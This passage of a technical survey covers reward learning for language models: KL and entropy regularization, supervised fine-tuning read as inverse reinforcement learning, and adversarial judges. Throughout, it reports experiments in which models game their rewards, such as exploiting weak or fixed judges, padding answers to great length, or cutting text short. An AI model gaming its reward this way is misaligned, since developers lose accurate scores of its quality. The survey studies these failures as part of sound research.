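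$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If $pM$ is 1,000, the gain stops growing at a divergence of 7.6. A thousand times as much data raises that limit to 14.5 but increases the largest possible gain by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The bound shows where extra divergence stops helping, but it does not by itself explain why quality falls afterwards.

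A KL penalty does not fully protect against errors in the proxy reward either. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are ones that the reference model would write once in a billion attempts. This adds only about 0.15 to the divergence. If the proxy's errors follow a normal distribution, an error that rare is about six standard deviations, so the average score rises by 0.06 standard deviations. If the distribution instead has a heavy tail and the rare error is 1,000 points, the average score rises by 10 points, which exceeds the added penalty for almost any $\beta$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues on these grounds that KL penalties do not guard against heavy-tailed errors.

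The penalty can also fail in ordinary training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of whether four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 could stop an 8-billion-parameter model from exploiting a weak judge. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also degrades at high divergence, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

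### Replacing the reference model with entropy

If the reference model protects only imperfectly, one might hope to do without it. Simple preference optimization (SimPO), a popular alternative to DPO from 2024, has no reference model and works well. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, showed that it follows from the maximum-entropy objective. With an entropy weight of $\alpha$ in place of the KL penalty, the reward is

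$$r(x,y) = \alpha\log\pi(y\mid x) + \alpha\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ again cancels when two responses are compared, leaving a loss that compares their log-probabilities. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the response's length and requires the preferred response to score higher by a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün stress that these two additions do not come from the derivation.

SimPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the same objective works online, where the model writes new responses during training and a learned reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. They ran more than 40 configurations.

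Their reward for a summary with $|y|$ tokens was

$$r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. Without the division by length, a model could collect a larger bonus by writing more, since almost every additional token lowers the log-probability of the whole. A KL penalty largely avoids this because an extra token lowers the response's log-probability under both models, and only the difference counts.

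| Model | Entropy bonus, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate $10^{-6}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | Over-optimized | Stable at $10^{-7}$ | Stable |
| 2.8B | Over-optimized | Over-optimized at $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | Stable |
| 6.9B | Over-optimized | Stable at $10^{-7}$ | Stable |

The 2.8B model over-optimized at all six entropy coefficients, from 0.01 to 0.5, and never did better than it had after supervised fine-tuning. The 1B model improved at the lower learning rate, but about as much as it did without an entropy bonus. The bonus shrank during training in stable runs and grew in over-optimized ones.

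Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that the entropy bonus has no restoring force. Suppose a normal summary has a log-probability of −40 under both the current model and the reference model, while a garbled one has −60 under the current model and −200 under the reference. The KL term penalizes the garbled summary by $140\beta$ and the normal one not at all. The entropy term, before the division by length, gives the garbled summary a bonus of $60\beta$ and the normal one $40\beta$. As the policy drifts from ordinary text, the KL penalty pulls it back harder, while the entropy bonus can reward the drift.

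Measurements during training fit this account. With the entropy bonus, each update moved the policy further than the last, even in runs that looked healthy at first. A much stricter limit on update size did not prevent the 2.8B model from failing.

They also flipped the sign of the entropy term, so that it penalized improbable text. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where every entropy bonus had failed, the 1B model trained stably with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 it was competitive with the KL penalty. No coefficient worked for the 2.8B model. Penalizing improbable text can therefore stabilize a small model, but this result is weaker evidence that the bonus caused the original failures, because the 1B model had over-optimized at this learning rate even with the smallest bonus.

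The two kinds of regularization also differed in strength. The KL runs multiplied the full log-ratio by 0.05. The entropy runs divided the log-probability by length, so for a 50-token summary, even the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, multiplied it by only 0.01. Some of the KL runs' stability may therefore come from a stronger penalty, although a stronger entropy bonus would only have increased the reward for improbable text.

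Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works offline because a fixed dataset and a fixed margin partly replace the reference model. When they trained the 1B model with DPO, the reference model's contribution to each comparison stayed within a narrow range, much like a constant margin. On the same task, however, SimPO over-optimized at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ whatever the margin, and did well at $2\times10^{-7}$.

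Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with only one random seed, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable could be partly chance. They used only one task, and all the models are small and old by current standards. They tried a second dataset of dialogues but could not get DPO to work on it reliably. They describe their explanation as correlational.

### Entropy bonuses in reasoning training

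Research on mathematical reasoning suggests the opposite. The reward in this research is usually verifiable, meaning that a program checks whether the final answer is correct. A common training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's entropy often collapses early in training, and the model then keeps producing the same few lines of reasoning and stops discovering better ones. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives one reason for the collapse, which is that language models represent different contexts by fairly similar vectors. Reinforcing a token in one context therefore also tends to raise its probability in others, and the model becomes more confident overall.

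A plain entropy bonus is an unreliable remedy. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (*Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, 2025) found that a larger bonus improved accuracy on hard problems but reduced it on easy ones, and that a coefficient of 0.1 caused a sudden drop on both. They therefore applied the bonus only to questions that the model often gets wrong, and adjusted it during training to hold entropy near a target below its initial level. The table shows average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

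| Starting model and method | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 32 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 43.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with Clip-Cov | 50.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO with adaptive bonus | 51.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO with Clip-Cov | 55.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO with adaptive bonus | 55.4% | 76.0% |

The gains over plain GRPO are large, but Clip-Cov achieves most of them without an entropy bonus, by restricting the updates that reduce entropy most. Preventing entropy collapse therefore seems to matter more than how it is prevented.

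Shen addressed the vocabulary problem with a bonus that measures entropy only among the more likely tokens at each step, so it doesn't reward raising the probability of the least likely ones. He also adjusted the weight of the bonus during training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0% over six benchmarks with GRPO, 45.2% with an ordinary entropy bonus and 46.8% with the restricted one. A second model of the same size averaged 61.6%, 62.5% and 64.4%. For each method, Shen reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions, so all the scores are probably somewhat too high.

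In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adaptive entropy bonus to keep a 7-billion-parameter model near its original entropy. The model eventually scored higher than one trained with plain GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Fixed positive bonuses also reduced the model's overconfidence in wrong answers. But higher entropy was not always better. During training, entropy had a correlation of −0.89 with single-attempt accuracy on a programming benchmark and 0.63 with accuracy on an instruction-following test.

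The different results are most likely due to the type of reward. An exact check gives no reward for garbled text, so a model that explores more widely finds more correct solutions. A learned reward model makes errors, so wider exploration also finds outputs that it wrongly rewards. The experiments also differ in models, tasks and learning rates, and none changed only the type of reward, so this explanation is untested. The successful bonuses were also small or adaptive, and were applied to models that already wrote fluent text.

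An exact reward also weakens the case for the reference model, because there are fewer errors to guard against. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models on mathematics with KL weights from 0.05 to 1, and the smaller weights gave higher scores. However, when the training answers came from outdated versions of the model, some runs were unstable without the KL penalty. *CARE-RFT* (2026) similarly reports that the penalty preserved factual accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) but limited the gains in reasoning. Some new solutions need tokens to which the reference model gives very low probability, and the penalty becomes extremely large for those tokens.

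The penalty also does little to preserve variety. *ARMOR* (2026) finds it insufficient to keep long training runs both stable and improving, partly because a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference model already uses them. If a model drops answers that make up 99% of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in their original proportions, its divergence from the reference model is only 4.6, however long the answers are.

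## Supervised fine-tuning read as inverse reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) derives a reward from how preference training changes a fine-tuned model. Several papers since 2024 have applied the same idea to supervised fine-tuning. They argue that next-token training on example answers already solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem, so the fine-tuned model's probabilities contain a reward. Developers could use this reward for further training without paying people to compare answers.

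### Adding a penalty to next-token training

The version of IQ-Learn that needs only demonstrations has a loss made up of behaviour cloning and a penalty on large rewards. Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrote it for language models with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathbb{E}_E\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s) + \lambda\big(\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary next-token training. The squared expression is the reward that IQ-Learn assigns to the token. It is zero when the change in value matches the token's log-probability. For example, a token with a probability of 5% has a log-probability of −3, so without discounting its reward is zero if the value is 3 lower after the token than before it. The values come from the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into next-token probabilities, so the method needs no second network.

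If no two examples share a prompt, a model could in principle reduce the penalty to zero without changing any of its probabilities. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position changes the value there but not the probabilities, so we can start at the end of each answer, where the value is zero, and work backward, choosing values that make every squared term zero. Any effect the penalty has on the text therefore depends on the network computing values and probabilities with the same parameters.

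Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on XSUM, a set of news articles to summarize, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In practice, the penalty improved quality slightly on both and improved diversity more, measured by how little a model's outputs resemble one another. An entropy bonus was a poor substitute, and at a weight of 0.1 it ruined the large T5 model's summaries.

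Experiments with PaLM 2, another Google model, covered summaries of Reddit posts (TLDR), GSM8K and English-to-German translation (WMT22). IQ-Learn did better than next-token training on all three at low sampling temperatures, although next-token training sometimes had the better trade-off where accuracy was low. In translation, the penalty weight that did best on the development data, 0.5, raised the test BLEU score from 32.3 to 34.6. A weight of 0.05 gave 34.8, so the exact strength of the penalty hardly mattered.

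Part of the gain may come from preventing overfitting. Next-token training overfitted on the translation data. On the smallest subsets of XSUM, its summaries got worse as training went on, while IQ-Learn's did not. Many kinds of regularization could prevent overfitting, though the entropy bonus did not. The gains were also larger on the dataset with longer answers, which fits the older argument that errors in imitation accumulate.

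The method takes little compute as long as it uses only the fixed examples. The table shows the time in milliseconds for one training step and for generating a batch of texts.

| Step | T5 base | T5 large | T5 XL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling a batch | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

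An IQ-Learn update takes between 4% and 44% longer than a next-token update. An online version also trains on the model's own texts, and sampling them takes additional time. On GSM8K, it made the outputs more diverse but barely more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model can't take back a token. In a toy maze where the agent could return after a wrong move, online training raised the success rate by more than 11% over offline training. When the agent could not return, the difference was within the margin of error.

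GAIL, which trains against a discriminator, was very hard to stabilize on PaLM 2. One reason is that a language model controls when its output ends. It can avoid negative rewards from the discriminator by ending the text immediately, or collect more positive rewards by writing up to the length limit, as a T5 model often did on XSUM.

### Comparing example answers with the model's own

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, learn a reward for complete answers. They look for the reward whose best policy, under the usual KL penalty, gives the example answers the highest probability. That policy is the reference model tilted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so this is the 2008 likelihood with a reference model added. The gradient also has the same form as in 2008. For an example answer $y$ and an answer $\tilde y$ that the current model wrote to the same prompt, it is

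$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r(x,y) - \nabla r(x,\tilde y)\big].$$

The reward model therefore learns from pairs, as in preference training, although nobody has compared the two answers.

They illustrate the benefit with a prompt that has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, of which only the third appears in the data. Fine-tuning to the optimum gives the third answer a probability of 1. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, their method gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, or 91% when $R$ is three times $\beta$. The other answers keep some probability only because the reward is limited. Without the limit, the best reward for the third answer is infinite, and the two methods agree.

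In one experiment, Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters were trained on only the preferred answers from a set of human comparisons. On test data, the model from ordinary fine-tuning gave the rejected answers higher probability than the preferred ones, while the models from reward learning gave the preferred answers higher probability. A separate reward model also scored the reward-learning models' answers higher than the fine-tuned model's. This version of reward learning trains two networks and takes about twice as long as fine-tuning, plus the time to generate answers.

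A cheaper version replaces the reward with DPO's log-ratio, so the language model is the only network. Its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term averages to zero when the answers $\tilde y$ come from the current model, so on average it doesn't teach the model to avoid its own mistakes, as it might seem to. Probabilities always sum to 1, so raising every answer's log-probability in proportion to how often the model writes that answer has no effect. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use this fact to prove that a closely related method has the same average gradient as supervised fine-tuning.

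This result does not apply to the version that Li, Li and colleagues ran, because it reuses answers from an earlier stage of training and passes the difference in log-ratios through DPO's logistic loss, which gives some pairs more weight than others. If the model generates its answers only once, the method is the same as self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which other researchers had derived from a two-player game.

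The gains were modest. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model averaged 59.48% on six benchmarks. Two rounds of SPIN raised this to 61.02%, and the best of four settings of the new method reached 61.03%. Pythia averaged 37.27% both before and after ordinary fine-tuning, and its best result was 37.69%. Training against the model's own answers seems to help the larger model, but there is little evidence that generating new answers more often adds much.

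### Removing the penalty

Without its penalty on rewards, IQ-Learn is exactly supervised fine-tuning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove this for text generation without discounting. IQ-Learn's objective for an answer of $H$ tokens is then

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Each term in the sum is the reward for one token. The proof adds and subtracts $V(s_t)$ in every term, which turns the sum into

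$$\sum_t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big) + \sum_t\big(V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big) = \sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + V(s_0) - V(s_H).$$

On the left, $Q - V$ is the log-probability of a token, and all the values in the second sum cancel except the first and last. The last value is zero because the text has ended, and the first cancels the $V(s_0)$ in the objective. This leaves the total log-probability of the tokens in the example answers, which supervised fine-tuning maximizes.

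The network of three routes gives a check. A driver who takes the exit and then the shorter road earns a total reward of −0.69. Subtracting the soft value of home, 0.56, gives −1.25, which is the logarithm of that route's probability, 2/7.

The 2008 method already fitted its reward by maximum likelihood, which makes the result less surprising. Ziebart and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, so fitting it could not produce most possible policies. A language model's logits can represent almost any policy, and if any reward is also allowed, searching over rewards is the same as searching over policies.

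Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in the recovered reward is at most $1/\mu$ times the error in the policy, where $\mu$ measures how strongly the objective penalizes large rewards. They conclude that the reward is at least as reliable as the policy. But the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without this penalty, and the bound goes to infinity as $\mu$ approaches zero. The bound therefore doesn't limit the error in a reward recovered from ordinary fine-tuning.

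### Credit for individual tokens

A reward for every token would be useful. In reinforcement learning with a single score per answer, the algorithm can't tell which of 500 tokens deserve the credit. For a fine-tuned model, the soft Bellman equations give

$$\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The log-probability of a token is therefore its reward plus a change in value, and the change in value is a potential-shaping term. Fine-tuning determines the log-probability but not how much of it is reward and how much is change in value.

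Suppose an answer has two tokens, with log-probabilities of −0.1 and −2.0. If all state values are zero, the rewards equal these log-probabilities, and the second token accounts for most of the low total. If the state after the first token instead has value 1.9, the rewards are −2.0 and −0.1, and the first token accounts for most of it. The model's behaviour and the total reward of −2.1 are the same in both cases. The total reward for a complete answer depends on the undetermined values only through $V(s_0)$, which is the same for all answers to a prompt.

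This ambiguity affects the evidence that recovered rewards track quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues added up the token rewards for each generated answer and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and a standard measure of quality, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly.

| Task and measure | Online IQ-Learn | Next-token training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries, ROUGE-1 (words shared with a reference summary) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
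| Reddit summaries, ROUGE-2 (word pairs shared) | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K, correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The low figure for GSM8K is understandable, since only the final number counts and most tokens make no difference to the score. The comparison with next-token training is harder to interpret because the correlations pool answers to many prompts, and next-token training leaves the offset $V(s_0)$ for each prompt undetermined. Arbitrary offsets could hide a ranking that is sound within each prompt. The positive correlations also come from the online version, which was also trained on the model's own weaker answers, so they do not show what a model learns from example answers alone.

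For further training, the split between reward and value matters less. Li, Vu and colleagues show that using log-probabilities in place of the unknown rewards shifts the total reward from any position onward by $-V(s_t)$. A shift that depends only on the text so far does not change the average policy gradient, although it can make the gradient noisier. They therefore drop the values and use the log-probabilities as the rewards.

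Another problem is that every extra token lowers the total. Twenty tokens, each with a probability of 90%, score −2.1 in total, while 200 score −21, so the easiest way to improve the score is to stop early. Li, Vu and colleagues correct this by subtracting the log-probability under a baseline, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token then has a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely.

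They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples, then continued with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the fine-tuned model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. These are the win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark:

| Model | Full method | One score at the end | Values left in | No baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
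| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 55.0% | 46.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 53.9% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 63.5% | 50.6% |

Without the baseline, the method brings no improvement, as one would expect if it favors short answers. Leaving the values in also lowers the win rate, even though the average gradient should be the same, so the noise they add matters in practice. Spreading the reward over the tokens helps Mistral a great deal but improves the other three models by less than 3 points.

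These results support the theory less strongly because the method needs a baseline. The reward it uses is the difference between two stages of fine-tuning, not the reward that the proof finds in the finished model. Maximizing this difference pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it. That may be a good way to improve a model, but one could arrive at it without inverse reinforcement learning. Results are best when the baseline comes from about halfway through fine-tuning.

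In one example, Li, Vu and colleagues changed "1.2" to "2.2" in a worked solution about overtime pay, and the wrong digit got a low reward. Such rewards may help locate mistakes, but a low score at a token shows that the token became less likely during fine-tuning, which can happen for reasons other than an error.

### Training a model on its own probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached the same equivalence concurrently in *Generalist Reward Models*. They went further, arguing that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward and that developers could skip the separate reward model. Their reward for a complete answer is the log-probability of the answer plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

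What reinforcement learning does with this reward depends on the regularization. With an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1, the best policy is the original model, so nothing changes. With no regularization, the best policy always writes the single most probable answer. A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ that measures distance from the original model $\hat\pi$ gives something in between:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \hat\pi(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

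Reinforcement learning on this reward thus amounts to lowering the temperature of the distribution over complete answers. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia 60% of the time and Sydney 39.9%, a $\beta$ of 1 raises Canberra to 69%, and smaller values bring it closer to 100%. If Sydney is the more probable answer to begin with, the same procedure makes that wrong answer even more probable. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which they call self-reinforcing bias, and suggest occasional corrections from people or a system of rules. They also note that repeating the procedure achieves nothing, because the new model is already the best one for the reward.

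Their main theorem compares two bounds on the reward lost relative to an expert. If the model's log-probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, the loss grows at most in proportion to $H^2\epsilon$ after ordinary fine-tuning and $H\epsilon$ after reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning stops errors from accumulating. But $\epsilon$ is the largest error on any token in any possible context, including texts unlike anything in the training data, where a fine-tuned model is least reliable. A smaller upper bound also does not prove a smaller loss. And the bounds concern only reward, so a policy that writes the same excellent answer every time is not penalized for its lack of variety.

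A second theorem shows that when the recovered reward is used to predict which of two answers is better, the predicted probability is off by at most $\alpha H\epsilon/2$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. For 500 tokens and a temperature of 1, this bound is below 100% only if every log-probability is within 0.004 of the expert's.

On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward gives the better of two answers a higher score, the method averaged 70.2%. The best of four models trained on preferences averaged 70.1%, and the best way of asking the same language model for a verdict averaged 64.6%. The method's accuracy varied widely by subject, from 91.2% on safety questions and 84.7% on chat questions to 56.7% in mathematics and 53.2% in programming, where guessing would give 50%. The language model was an instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5, so some of its judgement may come from training after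 the next-token stage. Instructions also change the reward, which is useful. With a prompt that described academic preferences, it ranked 76.9% of academic pairs correctly but only 52.6% of entertainment pairs.

In practice, Li, Xu and colleagues gave later tokens less weight when adding up the token rewards, which breaks the cancellation of values that their theory relies on. In the reinforcement learning experiment, each token counted 5% less than the one before, so the first 100 tokens carried more than 99% of the total weight. In a long solution to a mathematics problem, the final answer therefore contributed almost nothing to the total reward. Li, Vu and colleagues tried discounts of the same size in their method and got the best results with no discount.

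Even so, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gain probably came from the model becoming more consistent. In the paper's one example, the original model drifts into computer code and loses track of the problem, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. The experiment compared the trained model only with the original at the same sampling temperature, so it does not show how much of the gain lowering the temperature would have achieved.

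Token probabilities are an unreliable guide to whether an answer is correct. Liang, Li and colleagues note in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* that confidence scores based on these probabilities are often miscalibrated, and they look for signs of correctness in the model's internal activations instead.

The same log-probabilities are more useful when the answer comes from outside the model. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the log-probability it then assigns to a known reference answer. One part of the gradient reinforces reasoning that makes the reference answer likely, and the other is ordinary fine-tuning on that answer. The reference answer contains information that the model's own probabilities lack, so the model can learn that its preferred answer was wrong.

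### Why learn a reward at all?

A reward read off a model contains no information that the model lacks. The same objection applies to a reward model trained separately on the same data. By the data-processing inequality in information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. Turning human judgements into a reward model can therefore only lose information, and sampling new answers from the language model adds no new judgements. It would seem better to train the policy on the data directly.

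Swamy and colleagues make this objection precise. Suppose the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, where a policy's reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. Suppose also that every optimization succeeds completely. Then fitting a reward to human comparisons and finding its soft-optimal policy gives the same policy as fitting the comparisons directly. With a reference model, and the further assumption that the policy class contains the ideal solutions, standard RLHF and DPO also give the same policy. Both results hold for any amount of data.

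Their experiments contradict this equality. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, first with ordinary DPO on human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model of the same size on the same comparisons. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With the same optimizer and settings, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether they used all of the human comparisons or only a fraction. A round of online DPO even improved a model that had already finished ordinary DPO.

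They then tested several explanations that do not rely on judging being easier than writing:

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- |
| New samples provide new information | Their labels come from a reward model that learned from the old comparisons |
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | The gap remained when both versions used the same regularization |
| More samples make the optimization easier | Using nearly three times as much data for the online step barely helped |
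| Reward models can learn from more varied data | The online step still helped when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries |

A fifth explanation, that reward models generalize better than policies, had more support. A reward model that scores whole summaries predicted new human comparisons better than one that adds up token log-probabilities, and DPO's reward was worse still. The three ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many samples. But this doesn't explain why two networks with the same starting point and data would differ.

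Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks need less data to learn simple functions. Someone can judge a path through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction in every cell. Training a reward model first finds a simple reward function, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, whereas training the policy directly searches all policies. Training the reward model first adds no information but allows learning from less data. This is the old argument for inverse reinforcement learning, that a short description of the goal can replace a long description of the behaviour.

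If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested two such cases. In the first, the summaries had only two words, which left little to plan, and the online step improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it down. The online step brought no improvement, but an extra pass of ordinary DPO did, so the model still had room to improve. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as a larger one, as one would expect if judging summaries is fairly simple.

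The evidence is indirect because nobody measured the complexity of the judge or the writer. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve. All the experiments used the same summarization data and one family of small models.

The explanation also does not extend to rewards read off a model's logits. As Swamy and colleagues point out, a logit is a soft value, which already accounts for everything that could follow the token. Learning logits is as hard as learning to write, because a simple formula converts them into a policy, whereas turning a simple reward into a policy requires reinforcement learning. The rewards in *Beyond Imitation* and *Generalist Reward Models* are read off logits, so they do not benefit from judging being easier than writing. A model can still gain something by ranking its own outputs. When Swamy and colleagues used DPO's built-in reward to choose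 among a DPO model's summaries, the win rate rose, but a separately trained reward model chose significantly better ones.

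## Language-model judges as rewards learned from example answers

Judging an answer can be easier than writing one. A reward computed from a language model's own logits doesn't benefit from this difference, but a separate judge can. Since 2025, several groups have returned to adversarial training, which had given disappointing results on text between 2017 and 2023, with much stronger models as both generator and judge. The generator is a language model that writes answers. The judge is another language model that learns to distinguish those answers from a set of reference answers, and its score is the generator's reward.

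### The training loop

The systems differ in detail, but a typical round goes as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of questions, each with a reference answer.
2. The generator answers each question several times. If it reasons before answering, the program usually hides the reasoning from the judge.
3. The judge gives each generated answer a probability of being a reference answer.
4. Reinforcement learning, usually GRPO, makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.
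5. The judge trains on reference answers and new generated answers, labelled by origin.

Suppose the reference answers to a question use two good wordings equally often, while the generator uses the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. An ideal judge gives a wording the score $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ is its probability among the references and $q$ its probability under the generator. The first wording scores 0.5/1.4, or 36%, and the second 0.5/0.6, or 83%, so the generator shifts towards the second. If the judge stopped learning, the generator would keep shifting until it used only the second wording. A judge that keeps learning lowers the second wording's score as the generator uses it more, and at an even split both wordings score 50%.

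*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) shows that with an ideal judge, the average score is highest when the two distributions match. In the example, the average score is 40% at the 90/10 split and 50% at the even split. Real judges lag behind the ideal one, so the two models tend to overshoot and their scores go up and down.

### What remains of the maximum-entropy method

The loop can be derived from the 2008 likelihood. A reasoning model reasons before it answers, so the probability of a reference answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, which cannot be computed. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) therefore learn a reward $r$ for the answer alone, as Li, Li and colleagues did with fine-tuning data. The best policy is again the reference model tilted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the gradient again compares reference answers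 with generated ones. If $r$ is the probability that a judge labels the answer as a reference, following this gradient means rewarding the judge for correct labels.

Methods that learn a judge still alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy, and they still use a KL penalty, but the penalty is often very weak. Cai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so raising an answer's reward by 0.01 multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With a fixed judge, that policy would write little besides the top-scoring answers. Any variety has to come from continuing to train the judge or from stopping the policy's training early.

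Zeng and colleagues write the likelihood explicitly as the average log-probability of the demonstrations under the best policy for the current reward. The judge-based systems never find that policy. They take about one step of reinforcement learning and use the generator's current outputs, so they have no value for $Z$ and no likelihood to report.

Most of them also don't learn a reward that can be used after training. The modified discriminator of 2016 kept the reward in a separate term, but these judges are ordinary classifiers, as in GAIL, and an ideal one can no longer rank answers once the generator matches the references. Sun and van der Schaar classify adversarial inverse reinforcement learning as inverse reinforcement learning proper and GAIL as imitation without a learned reward model, a category that would also include most of the systems below.

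### Judges that imitate a stronger model

The simplest design trains the judge once, as Sun and van der Schaar did in an earlier paper, *Inverse-RLignment*. According to Cai and colleagues, that paper showed that a classifier trained on demonstrations can pick the best of several generated answers, but did not train the judge and generator together or try tasks that need much reasoning.

Training a generator against a fixed judge is riskier than using the judge to pick answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed judges with ones that kept learning in generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a commercial model that gives users its text but not its probabilities. With a fixed judge, the student began to exploit the reward after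 about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, unlike anything from the teacher. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the judge kept learning.

The students had 3 to 14 billion parameters and trained on 200,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored their answers to held-out chat prompts against its own, with a score of 50 meaning equal quality.

| Student | Before distillation | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
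| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The teacher scored 51.7. The gains over fine-tuning were small but appeared for every student and on all four test sets. Human raters also preferred the GAD students in most comparisons. Both the student and the judge need a warm-up. When Ye and colleagues skipped the judge's warm-up, the 7B student did slightly worse than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

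Distillation may not need a moving judge, however. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected one set of answers from the untrained student, then ran DPO with the teacher's answers as preferred and the student's as rejected. The method matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, trained ten times as fast and used 27% less peak memory. It relies on the student being clearly worse than the teacher, so that every pair is labelled correctly without checking.

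### Judges for reasoning

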